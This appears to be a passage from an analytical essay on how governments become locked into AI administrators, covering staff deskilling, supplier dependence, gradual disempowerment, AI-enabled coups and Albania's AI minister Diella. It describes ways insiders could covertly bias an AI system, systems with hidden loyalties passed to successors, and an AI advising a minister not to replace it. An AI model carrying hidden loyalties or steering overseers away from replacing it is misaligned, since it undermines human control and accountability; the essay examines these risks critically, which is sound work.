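It becomes harder for a ministry to stop using an AI system as it makes changes that each save money or trouble. The ministry does not replace officers who leave, and those who stay lose practice. It redesigns its records and procedures for machines, and contracts and data formats tie it to one supplier. Other agencies then start to rely on the system's decisions in their own work.

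### How long it takes to rebuild a staff

Suppose the ministry hired no benefit officers after the system took over, and 20 percent of those remaining left each year for retirement or other jobs. Of the original 1,000 officers, 328 would remain after five years and 107 after ten. If the system stopped after five years, the 328 officers could decide 3,280 cases a day at their old pace, and the backlog would grow by 6,720 cases a day.

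Suppose also that the ministry can train 100 new officers a year and that nobody else leaves. It is 672 officers short, so it needs 6.7 years to return to 1,000. After *t* years of decline, rebuilding takes 10 × (1 − 0.8^*t*) years, which is longer than a four-year parliamentary term once *t* passes about 2.3. If a government introduced the system on its first day in office and served a full term, its successor would need 5.9 years to rebuild the staff.

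These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them.

| Assumption | Rebuilding time after five years of decline | Years of decline before rebuilding takes more than four years |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 6.7 years | 2.3 |
| Only 10 percent leave each year during the decline | 4.1 years | 4.8 |
| The ministry can train 200 a year | 3.4 years | 7.2 |
| The ministry can train 50 a year | 13.4 years | 1.0 |
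| 700 officers are enough | 3.7 years | 5.4 |
| 5 percent leave each year during rebuilding | 10 years | 1.2 |
| The ministry can train one newcomer a year for every ten officers it has | 11.7 years | 1.7 |

Training capacity makes the largest difference. The ministry must once have trained 200 officers a year to keep 1,000 when 20 percent left annually, so a capacity of 100 means it has also lost half of its training. If 20 percent kept leaving each year during the rebuilding, the service would stop growing at 500 officers, because it would then lose 100 a year, as many as it trained.

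The model overstates the difficulty in some respects. With better software, each officer might decide 14 or 15 cases a day, so 700 officers would be enough. In an emergency, the ministry could also recall retired officers, or keep paying everyone last month's amount while it caught up. It could leave the system running until the new staff were ready. That would protect claimants, but it would keep the system in charge for most of a decade after Parliament had voted to remove it.

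Canada's federal government had a similar experience with ordinary payroll software. Before it launched Phoenix in 2016, it cut about 1,200 pay advisers across its departments and replaced them with fewer than half as many in a central office. Phoenix then paid tens of thousands of public servants too much, too little or nothing. The government could not simply go back, because it had retired the old system and lost many of the people who knew how to run it. In 2018 it announced that it would eventually replace Phoenix, but it was still using the software in 2025.

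### Whether the remaining officials keep their skills

The staffing model assumes that an officer who has spent five years watching the system work is as good as one who has spent five years deciding ten cases a day. The best-known evidence against this comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics introduced AI that points out growths during examinations of the bowel, but they used it only on some days. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4 percent of 648 in the three months after.

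The study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, and the later patients were slightly younger and more often male. The decline remained when the researchers adjusted for age and sex. However, the average number of adenomas per examination fell by an amount that could be due to chance, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. It also notes that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find.

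A Norwegian trial found no statistically significant loss of skill among doctors who stopped using AI in colonoscopies. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before they had AI and 27.2 percent after they stopped using it. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 36.3 percent. Neither change was statistically significant, but some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations after they stopped using AI, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

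Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. Pedersen and colleagues also summarise another study, in which detection rates without AI did not decline over three years.

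Delegation is less risky for a ministry if its staff can quickly regain lost skills. But a doctor who uses this kind of AI still steers the instrument and watches the screen, while an officer whose cases the system decides by default gets no practice. The effect in a benefits office may therefore be worse than the medical studies suggest.

Experiments with much simpler tasks have found that people perform worse on their own after only minutes of using AI. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, randomly gave some participants an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems and then removed it without warning. On the last three problems, the people who had used AI solved 57 percent and the others 74 percent. This comparison may have been unfair, because people who could not do fractions were harder to exclude when the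 AI could answer for them. In a second experiment, which tested everyone before the AI was available, the gap was smaller, with the AI group solving 71 percent and the others 77 percent.

In the second experiment, people who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed from the start. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in school mathematics in which a tutor designed to support learning largely avoided the harm that unrestricted AI caused. It also cites a study that found no later loss of skill. How officers use an AI may therefore matter as much as whether they use it.

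A ministry could also misjudge what its staff can still do without AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles, and their scores while using AI systematically overestimated how well they later did without it. A ministry that assesses its officers only while they use the system would overestimate their skills in the same way, and might not find out until the system stopped.

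None of these studies followed caseworkers through years of automation, so they make some loss of skill plausible but don't show how large it would be. Even if the 328 officers lost no skill, there would still be 672 too few of them.

### Records, suppliers and other agencies

Human officers work from a manual, a set of forms and their memory of similar cases. When the law changes, a ministry with an AI administrator updates the system's instructions but has little reason to rewrite a manual that almost nobody reads. After a few years, the manual describes rules that no longer apply. A claim that once consisted of letters and an officer's notes may also have become a collection of data that a person can read only with the system's help. Somebody would have to write new training material before new officers could learn the work.

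The invented country's ministry also depends on its supplier. The ministry may own its data, but a company owns the model, which years of small corrections have adapted to the ministry's work. Another supplier could import the old decisions, but its system might still interpret doubtful cases differently. Some claimants would then get a different answer even though neither the law nor their circumstances had changed, and they might well appeal.

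The first contract can be very cheap. Donald Kendal, in an opinion piece for The Washington Times (2025), refers to a report that OpenAI would offer its ChatGPT Enterprise product to US federal agencies for $1 for a year. A low price may simply help agencies try something useful, and it does not prove that the supplier plans to raise it later. But an agency that reorganises its work around the product during the cheap year will be in a weaker position to negotiate the renewal.

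Governments have struggled to replace much simpler technology. Britain's state-owned Post Office used Fujitsu's Horizon software for its branch accounts. When shortfalls appeared in those accounts, it prosecuted hundreds of the people who ran the branches. In 2019 the High Court found that errors in the software could have caused such shortfalls. The Post Office had already failed to replace Horizon by then, and still depended on it in 2025. The US tax agency keeps taxpayers' accounts in a system that dates from the 1960s, despite repeated attempts to modernise it. When unemployment claims surged in April 2020, the governor of New Jersey appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959 that the state's old computers still used.

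These cases show that public bodies can get stuck with a system they know to be faulty, but not how often this happens. The cases are famous because they went badly, and governments also replace software without anyone outside noticing.

Delegation also becomes harder to undo when other agencies build on the system's output. In the invented country, schools might use a benefit decision to award free meals, and the housing agency might use it to set rents. If the benefits system stopped, those services would have to stop too or collect the information themselves. A system that pays people is also much harder to switch off than one that only pursues debts, because people need the payments for food and rent. Robodebt only pursued debts, and no other agencies relied on its output, so the Australian government could stop at once when it accepted that income averaging was unlawful.

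### Why each year makes leaving less attractive

The political scientist Paul Pierson studied processes of this kind in *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics* (2000). A process has *increasing returns* if each step along a path makes the next step in the same direction more attractive than changing course. Early and perhaps accidental choices can then have lasting effects, which political scientists call *path dependence*. Pierson argues that some courses of action become "almost impossible to reverse".

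A government could keep a system it knows is worse than an alternative, without anyone acting foolishly, because switching becomes more expensive over time. Suppose a rival system would save the invented country 10 million a year. Replacing the present system would cost 20 million at the start, but two more agencies connect to it every year, and each adds 5 million to that cost. A government that counts only the savings within a four-year term will pay up to 40 million to switch. The cost passes that limit after two years. After five years it is 70 million, and although the rival would still save 10 million a year, the switch would take seven years to pay for itself.

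In a market, a rival firm might profit from helping customers switch, but citizens cannot take their benefit claims to a competing ministry. Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson's Path Dependence)* (2008) quotes Pierson's four reasons why politics is especially prone to increasing returns. First, political action is collective. If one agency in the invented country left the shared system by itself, it would have to pay to convert its data and still exchange information with every agency that stayed. Second, politics is full of institutions, so contracts and regulations accumulate around whatever system is in place. Third, those who hold authority can use it to increase their advantage over others. Fourth, politics is complex and opaque, which makes it hard to tell that an arrangement is failing, especially if the failing system supplies the figures.

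In *Bureaucracy*, written in the early twentieth century, the German sociologist Max Weber counted a fully established bureaucracy among the social structures that are "hardest to destroy". People come to depend on its specialised training and the way it handles many separate tasks as one process. If it stops, chaos follows, and the public can't easily improvise a replacement. Even a conquering army usually keeps the officials in their jobs and replaces only those at the top.

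An AI administrator would share this permanence, but the practical knowledge would be in the AI rather than in people. Weber thought revolutionaries were naive to believe they could abolish an administration by burning its files, because officials and citizens would still have the habit of following the rules. That habit lets a state restore order after a revolt or a defeat. A ministry that lost its AI system after ten years might still have every file, but few people who knew what to do with them.

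### Competence and control

Weber compared a ruler dealing with trained officials to a "dilettante facing the expert", and thought the comparison applied to a parliament or a whole people as much as to a king. When Frederick the Great issued decrees to abolish serfdom in Prussia, his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur.

*Competence versus control* (2020), by Kenneth Abbott and his co-authors, generalizes this observation. Theories of principals and agents usually treat delegation as a problem of information, but the paper treats power as the more fundamental problem. A competent agent has leverage over the principal because it can provide benefits and cause trouble. The principal can control the agent tightly, but this limits what the agent can do. The paper calls this choice between competence and control the *governor's dilemma*.

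The invented country faced this dilemma when its system requested tax and payroll records, which cut daily errors from 200 to 120. A minister who refused both requests would have kept a system that held less data about citizens and was easier to replace, but 80 more people a day would have received a wrong decision. Few ministers would defend that choice to those people. Fewer errors benefit people every day, whereas keeping control of the system benefits them only if something goes wrong.

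Wuttke and colleagues apply the dilemma to AI in government. They point out that in standard theory the principal has the stronger bargaining position, because it can offer the agent a take-it-or-leave-it contract. But a government that has lost its own experts and spent heavily on a system can no longer credibly threaten to leave. While the invented country still had its 1,000 officers, the cost of employing them limited what the supplier could charge. After five years the ministry can't quickly return to them at any price, so the limit is what another supplier would charge plus the cost of switching.

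Despite this dilemma, people can sometimes control agents more competent than themselves. Central banks and surgeons know far more than the people they serve, yet governments can change a bank's mandate and hospitals can dismiss a surgeon. Other experts can judge their work and take over from them. An AI administrator's competence most threatens human control when nobody else can match it, and the loss of the officers makes that more likely.

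### Dependence on a tool and on a decision-maker

A modern ministry could not work for a day without electricity, but that does not mean the power company governs the country. States depend on computers in the same way and are still recognisably run by people. An AI administrator may seem to be just another dependency of this kind.

Weber gives a good argument for this view. He argued that being indispensable is not enough to give a group power, because otherwise slaves would have held power wherever an economy relied on their labour. He even left open whether bureaucracy was gaining power in the states where it was spreading. So a country's dependence on an AI system does not by itself mean that the system rules it.

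When an AI administrator judges who counts as a carer, it supplies the content of the ministry's decision, and the ministry may no longer have anyone who could reach a different judgement and show that it was better. Dependence on a tool such as electricity exposes the ministry to breakdowns and higher prices, but electricity works equally well whether the ministry grants a claim or refuses it. If the ministry decides to treat carers more generously, nobody at the power company has to understand or agree. Electricity is also easier to replace. A hospital can keep a backup generator because all electricity is alike, while there is no standard substitute for a judgement about carers.

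Ordinary software falls between the two. It applies rules that a person wrote and another person can read, which is how the Australian lawyers saw what income averaging would do. But people can still treat its output as beyond dispute, as they did with Horizon. With any technology, AI or not, what matters is therefore whether officials can recognise a wrong outcome, say what should happen instead and make it happen, without relying on the system's own account. A ministry whose officials can do this depends on its AI much as it depends on electricity, even if it could not switch the AI off tomorrow. Officials would normally still be able to do this if an AI only drafted letters, but not if it ranked budgets using evidence nobody else had.

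A government can also come to depend on a decision-maker without signing a contract or losing staff. According to The Washington Times, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, worries that a US president might one day be unable to do better than follow an AI's recommendations. Like the benefit officers who could overrule a more accurate system, such a president would keep the formal authority to refuse, but refusing would seem irresponsible.

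A minister in the invented country who wanted to replace the system would face the same difficulty from the start. She would need to know how many officers to train, which cases to move first and how many claimants would have to wait during the change, and the system would have the best figures. It might honestly report that stopping now would leave 6,720 people a day without a decision. If it cared about those people, it would advise her to keep it, and nobody left in the ministry could tell her whether the advice was right.

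## Who controls the system when officials and taxpayers matter less

Suppose that before an election, a later minister in the invented country wants to slow benefit payments in every district that tends to vote for the opposition. When 1,000 officers decided the claims, he would have needed their help, and at least a few would probably have refused or told a journalist. Now he needs only someone who can change the AI system's instructions.

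### What people can withhold

A government depends on officials to carry out its orders, on workers and taxpayers to pay for them, and on police and soldiers to enforce them. All of these people can refuse. In March 1920, troops under General Walther von Lüttwitz occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a civil servant, as head of a new German government. Senior officials declined to work for him, the central bank would not pay out money on his orders, and a general strike brought the city to a halt. Kapp gave up within a week. Taxpayers can be effective too, though usually more slowly. After millions of people in Britain failed or refused to pay the poll tax, the government announced in 1991 that it would replace the tax.

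People do not always use this power well. In 1920 the leaders of the German army had also declined to defend the elected government against Kapp's troops. The Prussian officials who ignored decrees against serfdom were obstructing a reform, and Australian officials kept Robodebt running for years despite legal warnings. But a minister who needs many people to carry out an abuse is much more likely to have one of them expose it.

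Suppose each person who receives an improper order has a 2 percent chance of exposing it, whatever the others do. If the order needs *n* people, the chance that at least one of them exposes it is 1 − 0.98^*n*. The last column of the table assumes the minister has picked people for their loyalty, so each has only a 0.1 percent chance of exposing the order.

| People the order needs | Chance of exposure, ordinary staff | Chance of exposure, loyal staff |
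|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |
| 10 | 18% | 1% |
| 3 | 6% | 0.3% |

Officials influence one another, so fear of dismissal can silence a whole office, and one public refusal can encourage others. Exposing wrongdoing also achieves little unless a court, parliament or electorate acts on it. Still, a minister who needs three people to carry out an improper order is much safer from refusal and exposure than one who needs a thousand, even if the thousand are no braver than the three.

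### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to how states treat their citizens in general. People influence a state explicitly, above all by voting. They also influence it implicitly, because a state that needs their labour, taxes and military service has to avoid neglecting or antagonising them too much. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police. Drawing on the sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence helped make states more inclusive. For example, governments that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to provide schools and extend political rights.

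A state that depends on people has a reason to control them as well as to please them, which makes the example of schools less reassuring than it looks. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan, whose work the paper cites, has argued that many states expanded primary schooling to teach obedience, often after internal conflict.

AI could make a government less dependent on its citizens. If AI systems produced much of a country's output, the government could fund itself by taxing their profits. If they did the work of police and soldiers, fewer people would be in a position to refuse orders, and better surveillance might let the government stop protests before they grew. If they drafted and interpreted laws, citizens might be unable to use the legal system without AI.

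Suppose taxes on wages and household spending supply 80 percent of the invented country's revenue. A protest that withholds a tenth of those taxes costs the state 8 percent of its revenue. If those taxes later supply only 20 percent of revenue, the same protest costs the state 2 percent. A government might respond to the loss of jobs by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income. This would prevent poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that it would also give the state economic leverage over its citizens, who once had that leverage over the state.

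This can happen without anyone planning it. States adopt AI because it saves money and because they fear falling behind other states. They may also like that an AI system, if they can control it, doesn't build a power base, take bribes or object to orders for reasons of conscience. A government could want these qualities for good or bad reasons.

#### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may live well but have less and less influence. Crime falls, public services improve and elections continue, but politicians increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to keep basic freedoms or even meet their needs. The state pursues its own survival and treats human involvement as an inefficiency or a security risk.

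The invented country could reach relative disempowerment while every published measure of its services improved. Absolute disempowerment is harder to reconcile with a benevolent system, which would presumably keep paying benefits to people whether or not the state needed them. The system's benevolence could therefore replace the state's dependence on its citizens as the reason it looks after them. But citizens would then have to rely on the system staying benevolent, and so on whoever can change it.

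Elections may also protect people better than the argument implies. Pensioners supply little labour and no soldiers, yet many democracies treat them generously because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that election results are enforced only because officials, judges and soldiers would not serve a government that ignored them. If AI systems did most of these people's work, enforcing a result would depend on whether those systems kept serving a defeated government that refused to leave.

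The economic part of the argument may apply only in the distant future, or never. Kulveit and colleagues themselves note that labour's share of US output has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century. A ministry can replace its officials much sooner than a state can do without taxes on wages, so the check that officials provide could weaken first.

### The comparison with oil states

Some states, called *rentier states*, already depend less on their citizens' taxes because they get much of their revenue from outside sources, typically by selling oil. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who pay little tax take less part in politics, and that the government can use this outside revenue to keep the loyalty of elites and the army. They use rentier states as an illustration and do not test the claim, which researchers have disputed for decades.

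In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that countries more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. But comparing countries can mislead, because whatever made a country undemocratic may also have kept it from developing other industries. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed countries over time, using data from as early as 1800. They reported in 2011 that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not promote dictatorship in the long run and, if anything, did the opposite.

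Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil became an obstacle to democracy only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil industries from foreign companies. Before then, much of the money went to the companies, so one would not expect it to have made governments independent of their citizens. If Andersen and Ross are right, who controls the revenue matters more than how much oil a country has.

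Kevin Morrison found in 2009 that non-tax revenue is associated with greater stability in both democracies and dictatorships. This may help to explain why Norway, which was a democracy with strong institutions when it found oil, remained one. A country that is already democratic when AI profits begin to replace wages could stay democratic too. But if such revenue also stabilises dictatorships, it might make a government that had already escaped democratic control harder to remove.

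Experiments on the effect of taxation have also produced conflicting results. In Indonesia, Laura Paler found that people were more willing to monitor the local government and act against its leaders when she drew attention to the taxes they paid rather than to windfall revenue. But in Ghana and Uganda, Brandon de la Cuesta and his co-authors found that people demanded accountability for oil money and foreign aid about as strongly as for taxes. Citizens may care how a government spends money because they regard it as theirs, wherever it comes from.

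The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that states stop listening to people whose taxes they don't need. It also covers only part of what AI might change, because oil states still need human officials and soldiers, and several Gulf monarchies give a large share of their citizens public jobs. A state that could replace those people too would depend less on its citizens than any oil state has. The United Arab Emirates, long a standard example of a rentier state, plans to move half of government to agentic AI, but we can't tell from one country whether oil revenue made it more willing to delegate.

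### How a few people could capture the system

A person or small group *captures* an AI administrator when they gain enough control over it to use it for their own ends. Someone who wanted to delay payments in opposition districts could add an instruction to request one more document whenever a claim comes from certain addresses. They could instead retrain the system on past decisions chosen to make it more likely to flag those claims as suspicious. They could also leave the system unchanged and enter false information in the address register, so that it applied a fair rule to the wrong facts.

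Any of these changes would affect the whole service at once. An auditor could read a new line in the instructions, but biased training is harder to find because nobody can simply read a model's habits from its internal numbers. The 50 human reviewers might notice some unnecessary requests for documents, but each request could look like ordinary caution.

A single configuration is easier to audit than a thousand officers. One corrupt officer can take bribes for years without anyone noticing, but auditors can test the system with pairs of claims that differ only in the address. Automation could therefore reduce petty corruption and still make corruption at the top more rewarding. The risk depends largely on who can change the configuration and whether they need anyone else's agreement. Those people can include employees of a supplier that the ministry can't easily leave.

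#### AI-enabled coups

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers the extreme case, in which one person or a small group uses AI to take over a state. It describes three ways AI could make such a takeover easier.

- **Loyalty to leaders.** A head of government or army could replace people with AI systems that put that leader's orders first. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president demands such systems throughout the executive, with only minimal checks on whether an order is legal. Officials resign in protest, but the courts let the plan go ahead.
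- **Hidden loyalties.** A developer could build a system that seems to serve the public but secretly serves someone else. If that system then helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Researchers have already built models that hide their aims in tests, although only as demonstrations.
- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade or attack computer networks with abilities that nobody else could match.

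Forethought says this would take AI far more capable than anything available in 2025, including systems better than top human experts at tasks such as strategic planning and cyberattacks. The routes that depend on AI loyalty also require governments or armies to rely on such systems. But they don't require an AI to escape its developers' control, because a developer who can reliably make an AI system serve the public can also make it serve one person.

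A benevolent system might refuse to help with a coup, as an honest official would. Forethought recommends that developers build in this kind of refusal, with rules that AI systems follow the law and do not assist coups. But this is in tension with corrigibility. A minister can easily correct a system that obeys all her instructions, but she can misuse it just as easily. If the system can refuse her, it has to judge which instructions are legitimate, and it may refuse a lawful correction by mistake. Requiring it to obey its legitimate overseers does not settle who they are when, for example, a president orders it to continue and a court orders it to stop.

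### Albania's AI minister

People can profit from control of a government system without staging a coup. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister to Diella, an AI assistant that began as a chatbot on the government's online portal, and put it in charge of public procurement. According to MercoPress (2025), he promised that public tenders would be "100% free of corruption" and claimed that ministers no longer made decisions on bids.

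Rama also said that the government was not making Diella responsible for governing or for final decisions, according to Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*. Diella would process data and supply quick answers. This makes the promise hard to keep, because an official who makes the final decision can still take a bribe.

Rama's main argument was that Diella has no friends or relatives to favour, unlike people in a small country where everyone knows someone. But a system without such ties can still serve a particular person. Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026) reports that Rama called Diella his daughter and added, half jokingly, that "she is very loyal to her father." The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which developed and runs Diella, reports directly to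 the prime minister, according to Kosmo's *Albaniens KI-Ministerin vor Gericht*.

#### The case against the agency's leaders

Tirana Times (2025) reported that anti-corruption prosecutors placed AKSHI's director and deputy director under house arrest in December 2025. Prosecutors suspect both of belonging to a criminal group that manipulated the agency's tenders. According to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*, they allege that the two officials helped favour certain companies through unlawful criteria, and that businessmen in the group intimidated competitors into withdrawing their appeals. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) adds that officials allegedly took bribes in return for contracts worth tens of millions of euros.

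These are allegations. In October 2026 the investigation was continuing and the former director still had to report to prosecutors twice a month, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!*. ABC Color reported in September that there was no sign that anyone had used the Diella platform itself for wrongdoing.

Kosmo reports that Rama defended AKSHI by claiming that its online services had saved citizens more than 600 million euros and over 7,000 years of queueing. Even if this is true, an agency can save people time and still award its contracts unfairly.

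The alleged use of unlawful criteria shows why an incorruptible scorer would not be enough. Suppose firm A's bid scores 82 out of 100 and firm B's scores 79. An official who wants B to win adds a criterion, worth 5 percent of the total, for experience with a product that only B has used. A's total falls to 77.9, while B's rises to 80.05 (0.95 × 79 + 5). An AI system that applies the criteria perfectly will now recommend B. It might notice that only B can meet the new criterion, but only if someone has asked it to look for such problems, and its warning will help only if someone takes it seriously.

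#### Diella in late 2026

A year after Diella's appointment, reporters from the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network found that its role in tenders was still unclear. The head of the procurement agency told them the project was still in development and the technical specifications were barely finished, according to ABC Color.

The Constitutional Court has since described Diella much more modestly than Rama did. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament had challenged the presidential decrees that made the prime minister responsible for creating a virtual AI minister. The court rejected the challenge on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) reports the court's finding that Diella is an AI platform without legal personality and that the decrees did not make it a member of the cabinet. A technological tool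 cannot acquire or transfer an official's powers, so the official remains accountable for how he or she uses it.

The court did not rule on the substance of the complaint because it found that the decrees were not general rules it could review and that the members lacked standing. Two judges disagreed. They thought the court should have examined the complaint because a minister must be a person who can bear political and legal responsibility. The court also said that institutions must be able to suspend an AI system if someone might manipulate its data, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026).

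Meanwhile, the government was planning a new electronic procurement system. In a speech published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said that Diella would supervise how technical specifications were drafted, spending limits calculated and bids evaluated. It would also compile a file on every business from more than 40 public registers, so that firms no longer had to collect the documents themselves. The government says that people will still make the decisions. But an official who could influence Diella's work on the specifications could favour a firm before anyone submitted a bid.

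In the same speech, Rama said that contracts negotiated without competition had fallen from 31 percent of procedures in 2012 to 2.4 percent in the year before the speech. If that is right, Albania made most of this progress without Diella. The figure also doesn't fully measure how honest procurement is, because a tender would still count as competitive if a rival withdrew its appeal after threats.

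No one has yet shown that Diella plays a part in awarding contracts, so we can't use the case to judge whether AI would assess bids more honestly than people. The case does show that a government can advertise a system as free of human interests even though the people who build and run it may have strong interests of their own. Digi24 reports that Jorida Tabaku, an opposition member of parliament, warned that such a system could become a black box that centralises power instead of exposing abuses if the people and institutions behind it lack integrity.

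The methods prosecutors describe involved several people and left victims who could testify. But a corrupt insider who changed how an AI system scored bids might need no accomplices, and the losing firms might never suspect anything.

### Whether AI could strengthen citizens instead

People outside government can use AI too. In 2016 volunteers in Brazil launched Rosie, a program that searched the expense claims of members of congress for suspicious items. In 2018 Transparency International's branch in Ukraine introduced software that learned to find suspicious tenders in the country's public procurement data. Such tools can let a few journalists or campaigners search records in ways that only large institutions once could. Caputo expects similar gains for courts and legislators.

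AI could also help people with their own cases. If a ministry's refusal letters left out the calculation, an AI assistant on claimants' phones might work out what each claimant should have received. The ministry would then no longer benefit from leaving the calculation out, even if it never agreed to change its letters.

But the assistant would need the claimant's data and the rules, and the Dutch parents who received blacked-out files could have given it little information. An assistant from the ministry's own supplier might repeat the ministry's misreading of the rules. A tribunal would also have to handle the extra appeals, which the ministry could use AI to contest. Better tools for citizens are therefore most useful where the law gives citizens access to records and an independent body can enforce the result. Brazil's and Ukraine's tools relied on public data, and in Albania independent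 prosecutors had the power to arrest the heads of a state agency.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, argues that societies can still choose how to distribute the power that AI brings. In *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on his blog Windows on Theory, he accepts that concentrated power could be the "default path". The most capable systems are becoming larger and more expensive, so a few organisations may capture most of their value, and governments and companies may be tempted to hand over control to gain an advantage. He contrasts this with the 1970s, when hobbyists who distrusted mainframes helped create personal computers.

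Barak argues that the greater capability of larger systems does not determine who controls them. People, institutions and legislators can decide how much individual autonomy to give up for efficiency or safety. He is wary of arguments that safety requires a responsible company, the government or a well-intentioned AI to be in charge, because governments have often used real threats, such as Soviet spies and terrorism, to justify taking away people's freedom.

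Kulveit and colleagues would probably answer that competition puts those who keep people involved at a disadvantage. This is a serious problem for armies and many companies, but less so for a benefits office. If the invented country kept several hundred officers, it would pay more and some claimants would wait longer, but no rival ministry could take the office's work away. Ordinary administration may therefore be one of the areas where a country can most easily make the choice Barak describes.

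He thinks countries have to build this distribution of power into AI from the beginning, because a centralised system may never lead to a decentralised one. He attributes the long success of the United States to its checks and balances, since not all of its presidents have been exceptionally good or intelligent. He likewise writes that an AI model's personality, however good, is "never a substitute for our democratic process."

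## Whether unaccountable rule is wrong if it governs well

Barak's remark that an AI's good character cannot replace the democratic process would not persuade everyone. If the system in the invented country decides 98 percent of benefit cases correctly and the officers decided 90 percent correctly, it makes 200 mistakes a day where they made 1,000, which is 200,000 fewer a year. Anyone who wants the officers back for the sake of accountability has to explain to the people affected why accountability justifies the additional wrong decisions.

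### The case for a benevolent ruler

Plato's *Republic*, written in the fourth century BC, contains the classic argument for rule by experts. Plato compares a city to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm although none of them has learned navigation. They dismiss the one man who has learned it as a useless stargazer. Plato thinks ruling is also a skill, so the few people who master it should rule. To stop these rulers from serving themselves, he would forbid them private property and keep them from knowing which children were theirs.

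Plato was less hopeful in the *Laws*, a later work, where he wrote that no human being can hold complete power over human affairs without becoming arrogant and unjust. In a myth he tells there, a god therefore put superior spirits in charge of people, just as people look after goats rather than putting other goats in charge of them.

Supporters of an AI administrator could claim to have built such a ruler. The journalist Nicole Anliker reports that when Rama introduced Albania's AI minister, Diella, he said it never sleeps, draws no salary and has no cousins to favour. Plato had to abolish the family to keep his rulers from favouring relatives. But Rama's government claimed much less for Diella than Plato did for his rulers. The speech it had Diella deliver to parliament in September 2025 described the system as "not here to replace people, but to help them" (Fortune, 2025).

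Plato's argument appeals most to *instrumentalists*, who think a government is justified by its results. The philosopher Richard Arneson holds that nobody has a basic right to a share of power over other people, and that the best system is the one that best protects everyone's important interests over time. Jason Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016) compares voters to a jury. A defendant should not have to accept a verdict from jurors who ignored the evidence, and Brennan thinks citizens have a similar complaint against decisions that ignorant voters make for them. He suggests trying *epistocracy*, or rule by the knowledgeable, for example by giving better-informed people more votes. Neither philosopher recommends a dictator, but their principles seem to allow an AI ruler if it governed better.

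David Estlund, who opposes epistocracy, set out the reasoning that he thinks its opponents have to answer. It concerns *legitimacy*, the property that gives a government rightful authority over people. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, presents it roughly as follows:

1. We should judge the legitimacy of public decision-making at least partly by outcomes that are good or bad whatever procedure produced them.
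2. In any society, some people are better than others at recognising those outcomes.
3. If so, decision-making is more likely to be legitimate when those people have all or most of the authority.
4. Therefore, legitimacy is more likely when authority is concentrated in the people who know best.

Danaher points out that the group with better knowledge may change over time and may be better only at certain decisions. People could likewise favour algorithms for being better at certain decisions.

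### The record of autocrats

An instrumentalist has to ask how well unaccountable rulers have governed. Defenders of such rulers usually cite Deng Xiaoping in China or Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore, whose countries grew rapidly. Easterly (2011) notes in *Benevolent Autocrats* that autocracies do not reliably grow faster or slower than democracies on average, but their growth varies more. Most episodes of very fast growth therefore happen under autocrats, and so do many disasters.

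This makes it easy to confuse the chance that a booming country is an autocracy with the chance that an autocracy will boom. Suppose 10 of 100 autocracies and 1 of 50 democracies have an economic boom. Ten of the 11 booming countries are autocracies, but a country that chose autocracy would still have only a one in ten chance of a boom. Easterly also found that growth varies much more within a leader's time in office than between leaders, which is hard to explain if good and bad autocrats cause most of the variation.

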